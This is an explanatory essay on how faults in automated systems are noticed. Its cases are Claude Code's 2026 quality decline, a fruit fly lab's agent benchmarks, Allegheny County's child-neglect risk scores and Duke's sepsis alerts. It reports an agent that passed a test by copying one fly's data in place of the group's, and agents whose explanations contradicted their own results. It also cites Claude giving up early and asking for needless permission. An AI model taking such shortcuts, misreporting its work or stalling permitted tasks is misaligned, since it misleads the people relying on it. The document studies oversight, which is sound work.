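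Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes also hid some of the damage. If a corrupted token puts a syntax error in a program, for example, the agent runs the program, sees the error message and fixes the line. A test that scores only the final program records a success, but a user watching the session sees the agent get something wrong that it used to get right.

Scores on coding tests also vary for reasons unrelated to the model. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same model on the same tasks with different limits on memory and processing power, and scores differed by 6 percentage points. They advise skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. The 3% drop from the length limit was about that size, so it would have been easy to dismiss without the controlled comparison.

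Better statistics would have helped. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) point out that an old and a new version of a system usually answer the same test questions, and that the questions both get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is better. Their method therefore counts only the questions that the old version alone gets right ($b$) and those that the new version alone gets right ($c$). If the versions are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to fall in either group, so the method checks whether $b/(b+c)$ is too far above one half to be luck. With it, the researchers could distinguish accuracy drops as small as 0.3% from noise.

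Suppose both versions have an accuracy near 50%, they disagree on 10% of questions, and the new one is 3 points worse. By the paper's formula, about 690 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A test that treats the two scores as independent would need about 3,400. Agents vary a lot from run to run, and if that raised the disagreement to 30%, the paper's formula would require about 2,100 questions. Running that many long coding tasks is expensive, but a large developer can afford it. Choosing tasks on which the fault appears is harder.

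That difficulty seems to have affected an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance. On April 6, 2026, the tracker showed "Nominal" while the lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active, as StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. A benchmark task normally runs from start to finish in a fresh session, so it would not trigger a bug that occurs only after a session has been idle for an hour.

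Other cheap checks look at the model's output probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach a model, over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, at a tiny fraction of the cost of repeatedly running a benchmark. This method can show that something on the server has changed, but not whether the answers are worse. It would have missed all three faults of 2026, because they did not affect programs that called Claude directly, as these checks do, rather than through Claude Code.

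### What users knew, and what they got wrong

Some of Claude's most prolific users were behind the complaints in 2026, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). The most thorough complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, whose team produced the session counts above. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that the team had "a very consistent, high complexity work environment" and had searched months of logs. The consistency matters because it is natural to suspect the tool when the work stays the same and the results get worse.

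Laurenzo's team found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing first. The team also counted the times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that these incidents rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. The counts supported the existing impression of the team's senior engineers, all of whom had described similar experiences.

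Laurenzo's diagnosis was weaker. It linked the decline to a new feature that hid Claude's reasoning. Cherny answered that the feature changed only the display, and that someone analyzing stored transcripts could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. The report also dated the decline to February, before any of the three faults that Anthropic later confirmed. Cherny pointed out that Opus 4.6 had been setting its own thinking time since February 9, but maintained that this generally worked better. His reply did not mention the caching bug, which was still active. Claude had written the analysis, which is another reason to treat the details with care.

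This pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. Programmers get quick feedback on Claude's code but almost none on Anthropic's servers, so they are mostly guessing about the cause of a fault. Many suspected that the company was secretly rationing computing power. Anthropic denies that it ever deliberately degrades its models, and the faults it describes explain many of the symptoms without any secret rationing.

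Experienced users had also learned to watch for certain phrases. Several people in the Hacker News discussion treated "the simplest fix" as a warning that Claude was about to write a bad hack. One user who replied to Cherny had scripts that interrupted the agent whenever its reasoning contained "pragmatic" or "pre-existing issue", on the theory that Claude was making excuses. Another user objected that some of the problems Claude had called pre-existing really were. These scripts are crude automated tests based on familiarity with one tool, and they work only if the reasoning is visible. Cherny said that most people don't look at it, which may well be true, but hiding it by default made monitoring harder for those who did. They could turn the display back on if they knew about the setting.

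### User reports as a monitoring method

Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists the strengths and weaknesses of user feedback. User feedback can reveal problems the developer did not anticipate, and it comes with real examples. But it leans toward severe problems, and users rarely explain why something failed.

Complaints about a new fault are also hard to distinguish from the usual ones. In an invented example, 100,000 people use a tool each day and about 1,000 of them complain, give or take 100. A fault that reaches 0.8% of users and makes a tenth of them complain adds 80 complaints, too few to notice. If it reaches 16% of users, it adds 1,600. Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2025. It couldn't distinguish the early reports from normal variation, and complaints jumped on August 29. Even then, staff did not immediately connect the jump to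 that day's load balancing change, which looked routine.

The developer has some reason to be skeptical of users' complaints. Anthropic first admitted a fault in August 2025, after it had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Willison wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that the admission was notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. People may be impressed by a new model at first and then start to notice its flaws. One participant in the April 2026 discussion blamed this effect for the whole controversy. Others reported no decline and thought that breaking their work into small steps might have protected them. If so, the most careful users were poorly placed to notice the fault because their working habits compensated for it.

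Relying on users to notice faults also means that users suffer them first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and one complained of being led to question the quality of their own work. This is a problem for monitoring because people who distrust their own judgment are less likely to report a fault. Anthropic denies that it was not transparent and notes that it documented the causes in full.

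According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3%, which came from one evaluation of one change. Kennedy also warned that novice programmers would not catch the flaws. Those users add coverage because they see many outputs, but they may recognize almost none of the flaws. Flaws are even harder to catch in automated workflows, because nobody is watching. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that quality drops are obvious in interactive use but go unnoticed in a pipeline until "3 tasks downstream".

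### Privacy as a limit on expert review

Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit how and when staff can see what users write, especially if the users have not submitted it as feedback. When complaints rose in 2025, engineers therefore could not simply read a random sample of conversations. Fifty Sonnet 4 requests from the worst hour would have included about eight misrouted ones on average, though it is unclear whether a reader would have recognized the worse answers.

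Engineers therefore depended heavily on conversations that users had chosen to report. These reports leave out faults that users don't recognize, and they can't show how common a fault is. They also include no ordinary conversations, which a reviewer needs to learn what normal behavior looks like. Laurenzo's team, by contrast, had its own logs and could search all of them, including sessions in which nothing seemed wrong.

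Relaxing the rules would let employees browse the confidential code and private worries that people give Claude, and many would object. In 2025 Anthropic promised tools for investigating reported problems while maintaining users' privacy, and AI tools that read transcripts could reduce the need for employees to read them. Until then, the company relies on volunteers. It said in 2026 that it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults because people used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

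### A bug that passed expert review

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code and are surely among the people who know it best, but many were using a version for testing new features instead of the one customers had. An internal experiment made the caching bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The company now wants more employees to use exactly the same build as the public.

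The bug had also passed several human code reviews, along with automated reviews and tests. It arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning, so a reviewer who knew one of these parts thoroughly could still miss it. After the complaints came in, the engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

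Anthropic then ran its AI code reviewer on the old changes that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the code repositories needed for full context, and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that some of what an experienced engineer knows about how a system's parts fit together can be given to a capable model as text. Anthropic is therefore adding support for extra repositories to its review tool.

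The evidence is thin, however, because it concerns a single bug and the engineers already knew which changes to examine. The company does not say how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised, or whether it would have found the bug without the extra repositories, so we can't separate their effect from that of the better model. Opus 4.7 also came out only after the bug was fixed.

Even with access to all the code, a reviewer, human or AI, who didn't know how people use the product could find the bug and still rate it as minor. Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his own computer, after closing dozens more a few days before. He estimated that he did more of his prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

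## A fruit fly laboratory: a correct number from a wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case in a computational biology laboratory where an AI agent reached a correct result by a wrong method. Researchers found the fault only when they went back over the agent's steps. Claude's users, by contrast, complained because their results got worse.

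The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists turn pieces of ordinary research work into repeatable tests for coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent might have to run an analysis, compute a summary statistic or draw a plot. The team examines the agents' outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching them work, to learn whether an agent can do a task in a way that scientists would accept. Passi and Singh distinguish a method, an agreed way of doing a task so that others can trust, reproduce or contest the result, from an agent's "working", whatever steps it improvises to get there.

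### One fly in place of the group

In one task, the data came from videos of fruit flies near a small LED that turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to average each fly's speed separately for the frames with the light on and the frames with it off, then average each of these figures across the flies. It skipped the per-fly averaging, picked a single fly with a heavily labeled track, and in effect used copies of that fly's data for all the others.

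The speeds below are invented, in millimeters per second, and show how this can produce a correct answer.

| Fly | Light on | Light off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 23.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| C | 18.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| D | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| E | 26.6 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| Mean of the five flies | 18.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

If the test accepts answers within 5% of the true means, an agent that reports only fly C's values passes on all three numbers. It would fail if it used any other fly. Running the agent again on the same video may not expose the shortcut, because the agent may well choose fly C every time if that fly has the most labels.

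Even when the number is right, the method matters because people use a test score to predict how an agent will do on the next video, where the shortcut would probably fail. Somebody who needs only the average for this one video could reasonably disregard the method. The shortcut also discards the variation between flies. In the table, the effect of the light ranges from 3.0 to 14.8, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Five copies of fly C have a standard deviation of zero, so a biologist who calculated error bars from them would conclude that every fly responds identically.

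The agent's final figures passed the automated test, which compared them with an answer key but had no information about how many flies they were based on. The scientists were satisfied at first because the output file was tidy and the values were within tolerance. Mitchell and colleagues say that experienced programmers make a similar mistake when they assume code is correct because it passes its unit tests.

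The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, later described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The laboratory's norm, "compute per fly, then average", was easy to put into words, unlike the vague unease that OpenAI reported among its GPT-4o testers. Ryo's colleagues presumably knew the norm too, but knowing it did not help until somebody looked at the agent's steps.

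People who write tests can be lucky in the same way. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis tasks, once had a reference solution that compared each industrial process's average with zero instead of with that process's target. The error went unnoticed through three control runs because no process was near its target, so the wrong and right comparisons both found a difference.

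### One frame out of place

Another of the laboratory's tasks was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is moving through the air. The tracking software records the position of each leg tip in every frame. The agent has to calculate velocity from these positions, smooth out the noise and apply a cutoff. In Ryo's example, a velocity below 20 millimeters per second means stance and a higher one means swing. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent must also read a second file that marks the walking periods.

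Ryo's first check was a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, there was an earlier mistake, such as plotting the wrong body part. Someone who knows how flies walk can see this in seconds without reading any code.

The plot does not reveal every error. Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1, so frame 500 in one is a different picture from frame 500 in the other. If an agent passes data between them without correcting for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the two lines still alternate because the labels for both legs have shifted by the same amount.

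Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leg repeatedly spends 12 frames in stance and then 8 in swing. If the labels shift by one frame, they are wrong only where stance and swing meet, so 2 frames in every 20 are wrong and 90% are still correct. The share of time in swing is still exactly 40%, so a test that scored only that share would miss the error. But every lift of the leg is now timed one frame off, which matters to a biologist who wants to know whether the leg moved before or after the light came on.

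Passi and Singh present the one-frame shift as a problem Ryo described and do not tie it to a particular run, so it is weaker evidence of what agents do than the one-fly case.

### Reading everything or choosing a few cues

Reading the agent's log is the obvious way to find a wrong method, but logs are long. Passi and Singh take an example from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and four others write code, run it, read files and browse the web. The agents were asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. They exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it once takes about half an hour, as long as a deep check in the earlier example of an expert's working week.

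The figures come from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose the question, whose answer is Braintree and Honolulu, because the agents kept getting it wrong. They gave six people with computing backgrounds the logs of this run and a similar one, along with the correct answers, and allowed 15 minutes for each run. The participants read for about 10 minutes on average before they tried changing anything. Eight other people each spent half an hour on one of the runs with a list of its errors, and only two of them got the agents to produce exactly the right answer. Checking the fruit fly run is harder in one respect, because a correct answer gives the checker no reason to suspect an error.

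A language model can do some of the reading. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of bioinformatics tasks, uses one as a grader because full review by a domain expert would be impractical. But the grader receives only the names and locations of folders and files from the agent's log. It would probably have passed the one-fly result, since copying one fly's data might not change any file names. Passi and Singh also warn against simply asking an agent to explain itself, because the explanation may be coherent but false.

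They argue that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the overseer can see and interpret the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** the overseer can direct the work, for example by limiting the agent's tools or ruling out certain approaches.
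- **Intervention:** the overseer can pause, correct or undo the work before an error spreads.

Intervention depends on the other three, but Passi and Singh found that companies tend to concentrate on it, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. An approval button would not have helped in the one-fly case, because the scientists would have approved the result. They had the necessary knowledge but had not yet observed the agent's steps.

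Passi and Singh advise developers to make observation practical by showing a few telling cues instead of everything. They use Ryo's leg plot as a model. If each plot takes 15 seconds to check, a researcher could check 120 in the half hour that one long log requires. More records don't necessarily help. Singh (2026) notes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that they may not show how the actions of different agents are connected.

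But a cue helps only with the faults it makes visible. The leg plot would be useless in the speed task, where a better cue would be a graph with one line per fly, because five copies of the same fly would look like a single line. Someone who knows the science has to choose a new cue for each kind of task. A reassuring plot may also discourage people from looking further. Software could check the leg cue too, by measuring the correlation between the left and right leg positions and raising an alarm unless it was strongly negative.

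### Whether a better test could have caught the errors

A test that required a row of speeds for each fly would probably have caught the first error, but such a requirement tells the agent part of the method. The laboratory had argued about this when deciding how much detail to put in its prompts. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task. Scientists using the agent for their own work also shouldn't have to spell out every step. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its team considered grading intermediate steps but found that specifying them could give away the intended solution. Instead, the team's experts reproduced the analyses, read agents' transcripts, and then defined "chokepoints". They used these to diagnose failures, not to set the score.

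A test can avoid giving hints by changing the data without telling the agent. If the laboratory lowered fly E's light-on speed from 26.6 to 11.6, the correct mean would fall from 18.0 to 15.0 and the difference from 8.0 to 5.0. An agent that copied fly C would still report 18.4 and 8.2 and fail. The test also accepts any valid analysis, since it requires only that the answer change correctly when the data change.

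Zhang and Li (2026) built tests of this kind for questions about gene activity in single cells in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* They made versions of the data in which the evidence for the answer was missing or pointed to a different answer. Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also got 83% right with no data, by using prior knowledge or ruling out the other options. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The agents answered correctly and also responded properly to both changes in only 41% of cases.

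These tests need a statistic, chosen in advance, that determines the right answer for each version of the data. Zhang and Li found only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions that such a statistic could answer from the data supplied, and they dropped four of those because the data didn't support the official answer.

The test writer must also anticipate the kind of mistake an agent might make. Suppose an agent pools the frames from all the flies and takes one average. If each fly has the same number of frames, this gives the right means, even after the change to fly E. The error appears only when the frame counts differ. If fly E had four times as many frames as each of the others, pooling the original speeds would give 21.2 with the light on, not 18.0. A biologist who has seen people make this mistake would know to include a video with unequal frame counts.

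The one-frame error is easier to test for. The laboratory could make an artificial recording in which a leg lifts at a known frame and check that the agent reports exactly that frame. A programmer who had moved data between Python and MATLAB would be more likely than a biologist to think of this test, but would need to know that the laboratory's analysis used both. Ordinary software could catch either error once somebody suspected it.

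Even when a test catches an error, a person may have to explain it. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an agent that reported a p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) of 0.006. The automated graders correctly rejected it because the answer was 0.012. A person with statistical knowledge recognized that the agent had counted only one tail of the distribution.

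### Evidence from one laboratory

Passi and Singh quote from their notes of meetings on three days between October and December 2025, mostly with Ryo. They keep the laboratory and its staff anonymous, and do not say which agent made the one-fly error. They also do not say how many runs the team reviewed, or how many correct answers turned out to rest on a wrong method. The case shows that such an error can get past a test and a first look by experts, but not how often this happens. Newer agents may make such errors less often.

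The study doesn't report how long the reviews took, so it is also unclear how many agents someone like Ryo could supervise. The laboratory was testing agents rather than relying on them for its research, so its staff had an answer key and a reason to read the logs. Scientists who rely on agents for their research usually won't have an answer key, and they may have less time to read the logs.

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) reports similar evidence from particle physics. Coding agents had to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by the arrival times of light in a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent's results held up on the data it presented, but its explanation contradicted that data or claimed too much. Three of the Claude agents independently made the same mistake of measuring early light in a time window that stretched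 with the length of each event, a method that separated the particles well at 10 meters but not at 25.

Checking the agents' claims under changed conditions exposed the ones that were too general. To find the remaining cases, Eulig had to recalculate the results with a measure already known to work, and researchers won't have one for a question that is still open.

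## Child protection screeners and miscalculated risk scores

The fruit fly researchers found the one-fly error because they had a record of the agent's steps. Staff at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see only their tool's final output, a risk score from 1 to 20. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored most reports of suspected neglect since August 2016, and for more than two years a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The fault created a natural experiment on whether people who know their cases notice faulty output.

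### False zeros in the records

A call screener takes a report, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate. A supervisor then decides. The law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, so the score matters only for the rest.

The first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018, combined two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a court would remove a child from home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again if it didn't. Screeners saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. A removal score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which a supervisor could override.

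The models used more than 100 facts about each child, which the tool looked up through live database queries. Some scores were wrong because these queries sometimes returned zero instead of the true value, so a family with five earlier reports might appear to have none. Most of the errors were small. Some scores came out too high, perhaps because the queries returned zero for facts that lowered the score for many families, such as receiving public benefits.

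A check before the launch could easily have missed this. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that researchers scored historical cases in both their own system and the county's and compared the results. Historical records are complete, but during a call some of the information is still in temporary tables, and programmers had mistakenly pointed some of the tool's queries at the final tables. The county doesn't link this error to the faulty scores, but the mistake could produce this kind of false zero.

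### Decisions when the score was wrong

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score that screeners saw with a corrected score, produced by running the same model on inputs recalculated afterwards. They studied decisions from August 2016 to December 2017, excluding reports that had no score, that the county was legally required to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 records of individual children.

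When the score was too low, staff often acted as if they had seen a higher one. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators, who never see the score, then accepted more than half of the underscored group for services, compared with 15% of the others.

Wrong flags are a harder test because staff need a supervisor's approval to ignore them. Staff screened in 66% of all flagged reports but 57% of those flagged by mistake. This 9-point difference is uncertain. In a reanalysis with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 wrongly flagged reports, which gives the 57% rate a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

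The reanalysis also tested whether staff would have treated those 41 reports differently without the flag. After adjusting for the corrected score, the type of allegation and the individual screener, a wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. This effect did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but they took it as a hint of automation bias. Both results can be true, because staff may follow wrong flags less often than correct ones and still investigate some families only because of a wrong flag.

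The evidence on scores that were too low is stronger, although the errors were not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict them from the features of a case. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault. Underestimated reports had 1.7 times the odds of being investigated, compared with correctly scored reports whose scores matched the corrected ones. Once investigated, they had 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. Staff apparently noticed that these families were in more trouble than even the corrected scores indicated.

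### Correcting a score or ignoring it

Screeners had information that the tool lacked or had lost. They had heard the caller's account, while the first version of the tool didn't use the allegation. They could also open the county's data system, which still held the correct history when the tool had miscounted it as zero. They had learned to read those records before they had any scores to consult.

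With all this information, screeners could make good decisions without noticing that a score was wrong. Suppose a screener never looks at the score, and screens in 60% of families with long histories and 30% of the rest. If the tool mistakenly gives some families with long histories a middling score, the screener still screens in 60% of them. In the data, the screener appears to be skillfully correcting the tool's errors, despite not knowing about them.

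Screeners did not ignore the tool completely. After its launch, they screened in 77% of reports where the corrected score called for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of other reports, down from 61%. But they may well have ignored many middling scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high or low scores and disregarded middling ones. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on old data and its ignorance of context, and they were unlikely to change their decision. Disregarding middling scores protects families when a score of 12 is wrong, but it also means that screeners don't use the information in a correct one.

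Screeners can also err by overriding a correct score. Allegheny County DHS reports that many of the flagged children whom staff did not send for investigation were older, with allegations that didn't feel like abuse or neglect to the screeners. Hospital data suggest that high scores do generally indicate greater risk. Children with the highest removal score had a 0.65% rate of hospital visits for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% for those with the lowest.

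### What screeners knew about the tool

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in the same office. How much these workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family and what they believed the tool could and could not do. They also knew that the tool predicted something different from what they had to decide. Its predictions covered the next two years, while screeners had traditionally focused on the current allegation.

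Screeners had formed some of these views early. In surveys during the tool's first seven months, they complained that it did not identify outdated information or account for the progress of families already getting help. Only half were confident that it could assess risk accurately. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers who studied the office, describes a worker who searched criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

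Judgments like this affected the racial gap in investigations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined that gap, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended the analysis after the county supplied better data, including corrected scores. The tool alone would have sent 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool sent 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

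Part of that difference could be because the tool alone would have investigated more families. Fogliato and colleagues controlled for this by holding the overall investigation rate constant, and compared reports involving at least one Black child with all others. The gap was 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for the workers. It had also been 9 points before the tool existed, so the workers kept the tool from widening the gap but did not narrow it. County officials called the tool-alone scenario hypothetical. It is also unclear whether the tool or the workers were more accurate, because the tool was 4.5 points more accurate in the original analysis and the workers were 2 points more accurate in the rerun.

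### Many corrections and an undetected fault

A screener who overrides a wrong score protects one family, but to detect the fault behind it, somebody has to recognize that many scores are wrong for the same reason. There is no sign that the screeners recognized this. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not. Their 2022 paper credits the county with the discovery but does not say who made it or how. The county told the Associated Press that it had fixed the fault, which had lasted more than two years (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022).

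A person considered every one of these scores, so low coverage can't explain the delay. The county received 15,768 reports in 2017 and had 23 screener positions in 2019, or roughly 690 reports a year for each position. A typical report took 30 to 60 minutes. The supervisors' review was quicker, and the two supervisors whom Kawakami and colleagues observed made 14 decisions with the tool in an hour and a half, or about six minutes each.

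In the early surveys, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they frequently did. They told a supervisor, checked the data or contacted technology staff. But according to the Associated Press, workers disagreed with about a third of the scores, and people who disagree with a tool that often will find it hard to tell when a score they dispute is the result of a fault.

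Suppose a screener handles 40 scored reports a month and disagrees with a third of the sound scores and 60% of the badly wrong ones. If a tenth of the scores are badly wrong, they add about one disagreement to the screener's monthly total, which varies by about three by chance. Across 23 screeners over a year, they add about 290 disagreements, while chance variation is about 50. Pooling the screeners' overrides could reveal a fault that no individual screener could see.

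Even the pooled count needs a normal period for comparison, and there may not have been one. The first version ran for about 28 months and the fault lasted more than 24, so it must have begun at or soon after the launch. Screeners therefore gained almost all their experience with the tool while it was faulty. Comparing the inputs directly would have worked better. If the screen had shown "earlier reports: 0" and the family's file listed five, a screener could have spotted the error without statistics. Software could also have compared the share of zeros in each live input with the share in historical data.

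The county had no such automatic alarm at first and relied on analysts to spot strange inputs. This was hard because the original design called for about 1,000 variables, each calculated by its own script, and saved too few intermediate steps. By 2019 the county was developing automated alerts and had added a way for workers to report scores that seemed wrong.

Screeners' judgment did help expose a different weakness. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the model predicting repeat reports could give high scores to children in custody disputes, where people repeatedly call about the same issue. Staff found that high scores often did not fit the cases they thought worth investigating, and a comparison with hospital records also counted against the model. The tool's second version dropped it. This weakness affected a recognizable kind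 of case, whereas a false zero could appear in almost any family's score.

In late 2017, the hotline was short of staff and overwhelmed by calls, so screeners began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the tool. Some reports they had judged probably not serious turned out, sometimes a week or two later, to have high scores. Staff could see the problem, but front-line managers had not raised it, and Allegheny County DHS admits that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all."

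### Professionals who followed wrong advice

Results from controlled experiments are less encouraging. In the mammogram study described earlier, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists by almost half. Planted errors also lowered the diagnostic scores of the AI-trained physicians.

The screeners may have done better because their evidence was easier to use. A list of earlier reports plainly contradicts a low score, but a radiologist who doubts a suggestion has to go back to the same ambiguous image. The radiologists' first ten suggestions were also correct, which encouraged trust, while many screeners distrusted their tool from its first months. The form of the advice may matter too. A language model gives a physician a diagnosis with reasons, which can sound convincing, but a screener gets only a score and has to work out the case from the records.

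Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured success. The experiments had known right answers, so the researchers could count every error. In Allegheny County, the benchmark was a corrected prediction, which may be wrong about a particular family. Most displayed scores were also close to that benchmark. In the 41 reports with a wrong flag, where the tool put the most pressure on screeners, their record looks more like the experimental results.

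People may resist errors in one direction more than in the other. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offenses, but tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. The child protection screeners, by contrast, resisted scores that were too low. In both jobs, the mistakes people fear may influence which errors they catch.

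### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The decisions in these studies are now about a decade old, and the county has since changed the tool. The second version, introduced in November 2018, predicts only removal from home and includes the allegation among its inputs, as screeners had asked. By default, staff investigate the highest-risk reports, about 24% of the total, and a supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. A similar default screens out the lowest-risk 4%, and staff have full discretion over the rest.

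In 2023, the radio station WESA carried a report, *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*, that federal officials were looking into whether the tool discriminates against families with disabilities. A Stanford team has also completed a second evaluation of the tool for the county.

The county was still using the tool in October 2026. On its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County DHS describes the score as a support for staff's professional judgment, used alongside their experience and clinical expertise. The page does not explain how the county now checks that the live inputs are correct.

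The screeners' experience may also have changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that the screeners they studied had learned the job without a score, and questioned whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators who never ran a process by hand. Ten years after the launch, many of the county's screeners have probably never worked without the tool, and nobody has repeated the 2016 and 2017 comparison with them.

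## Hospital algorithms: the cost of watching each one

Every screener at the Allegheny hotline worked with the same tool, but a hospital may run many algorithms at once, each with its own inputs, users and ways of failing. Staff at two American hospital systems, Duke and UW Health, have described how they watched a single tool closely. Their accounts give some idea of the resources a hospital would need to watch every algorithm that way.

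### Nurses between a model and physicians

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognize early. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina once used pop-up alerts to warn of it, but staff received so many that they learned to dismiss them, according to the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The replacement, Sepsis Watch, sent warnings to nurses instead. The nurses started this work on November 5, 2018, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*.

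*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) describes a model that estimated every hour each emergency patient's chance of developing sepsis within the next four hours, using data such as age, earlier illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. An app showed each patient as a colored card: black for those who already met the criteria for sepsis, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. The app gave no reasons for these ratings. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital watched the cards, read the charts of patients marked black or red, and phoned the emergency physician in charge. If the physician agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse checked that the patient got the standard bundle of tests and treatments.

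The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and her coauthor Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the introduction of Sepsis Watch in a 2020 report for Data & Society. They called much of the nurses' work "repair work" because the nurses were mending the hospital's social order, which the tool had disrupted. Nurses were now telling physicians which patients to worry about, without having seen those patients themselves. To make this acceptable, they drew on their clinical expertise, their knowledge of schedules and their sense of a physician's mood, according to Data & Society's *disruption and repair*.

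Between January and April 2019, Sandhu interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses had worked out their own methods for calling physicians. They grouped patients from the same area into one call, avoided calling just before a shift change, and opened with a detail from the chart to show that they had read it. Some first asked whether it was a good time. The physicians still found the calls disruptive, but they paid more attention to a person than to a pop-up alert.

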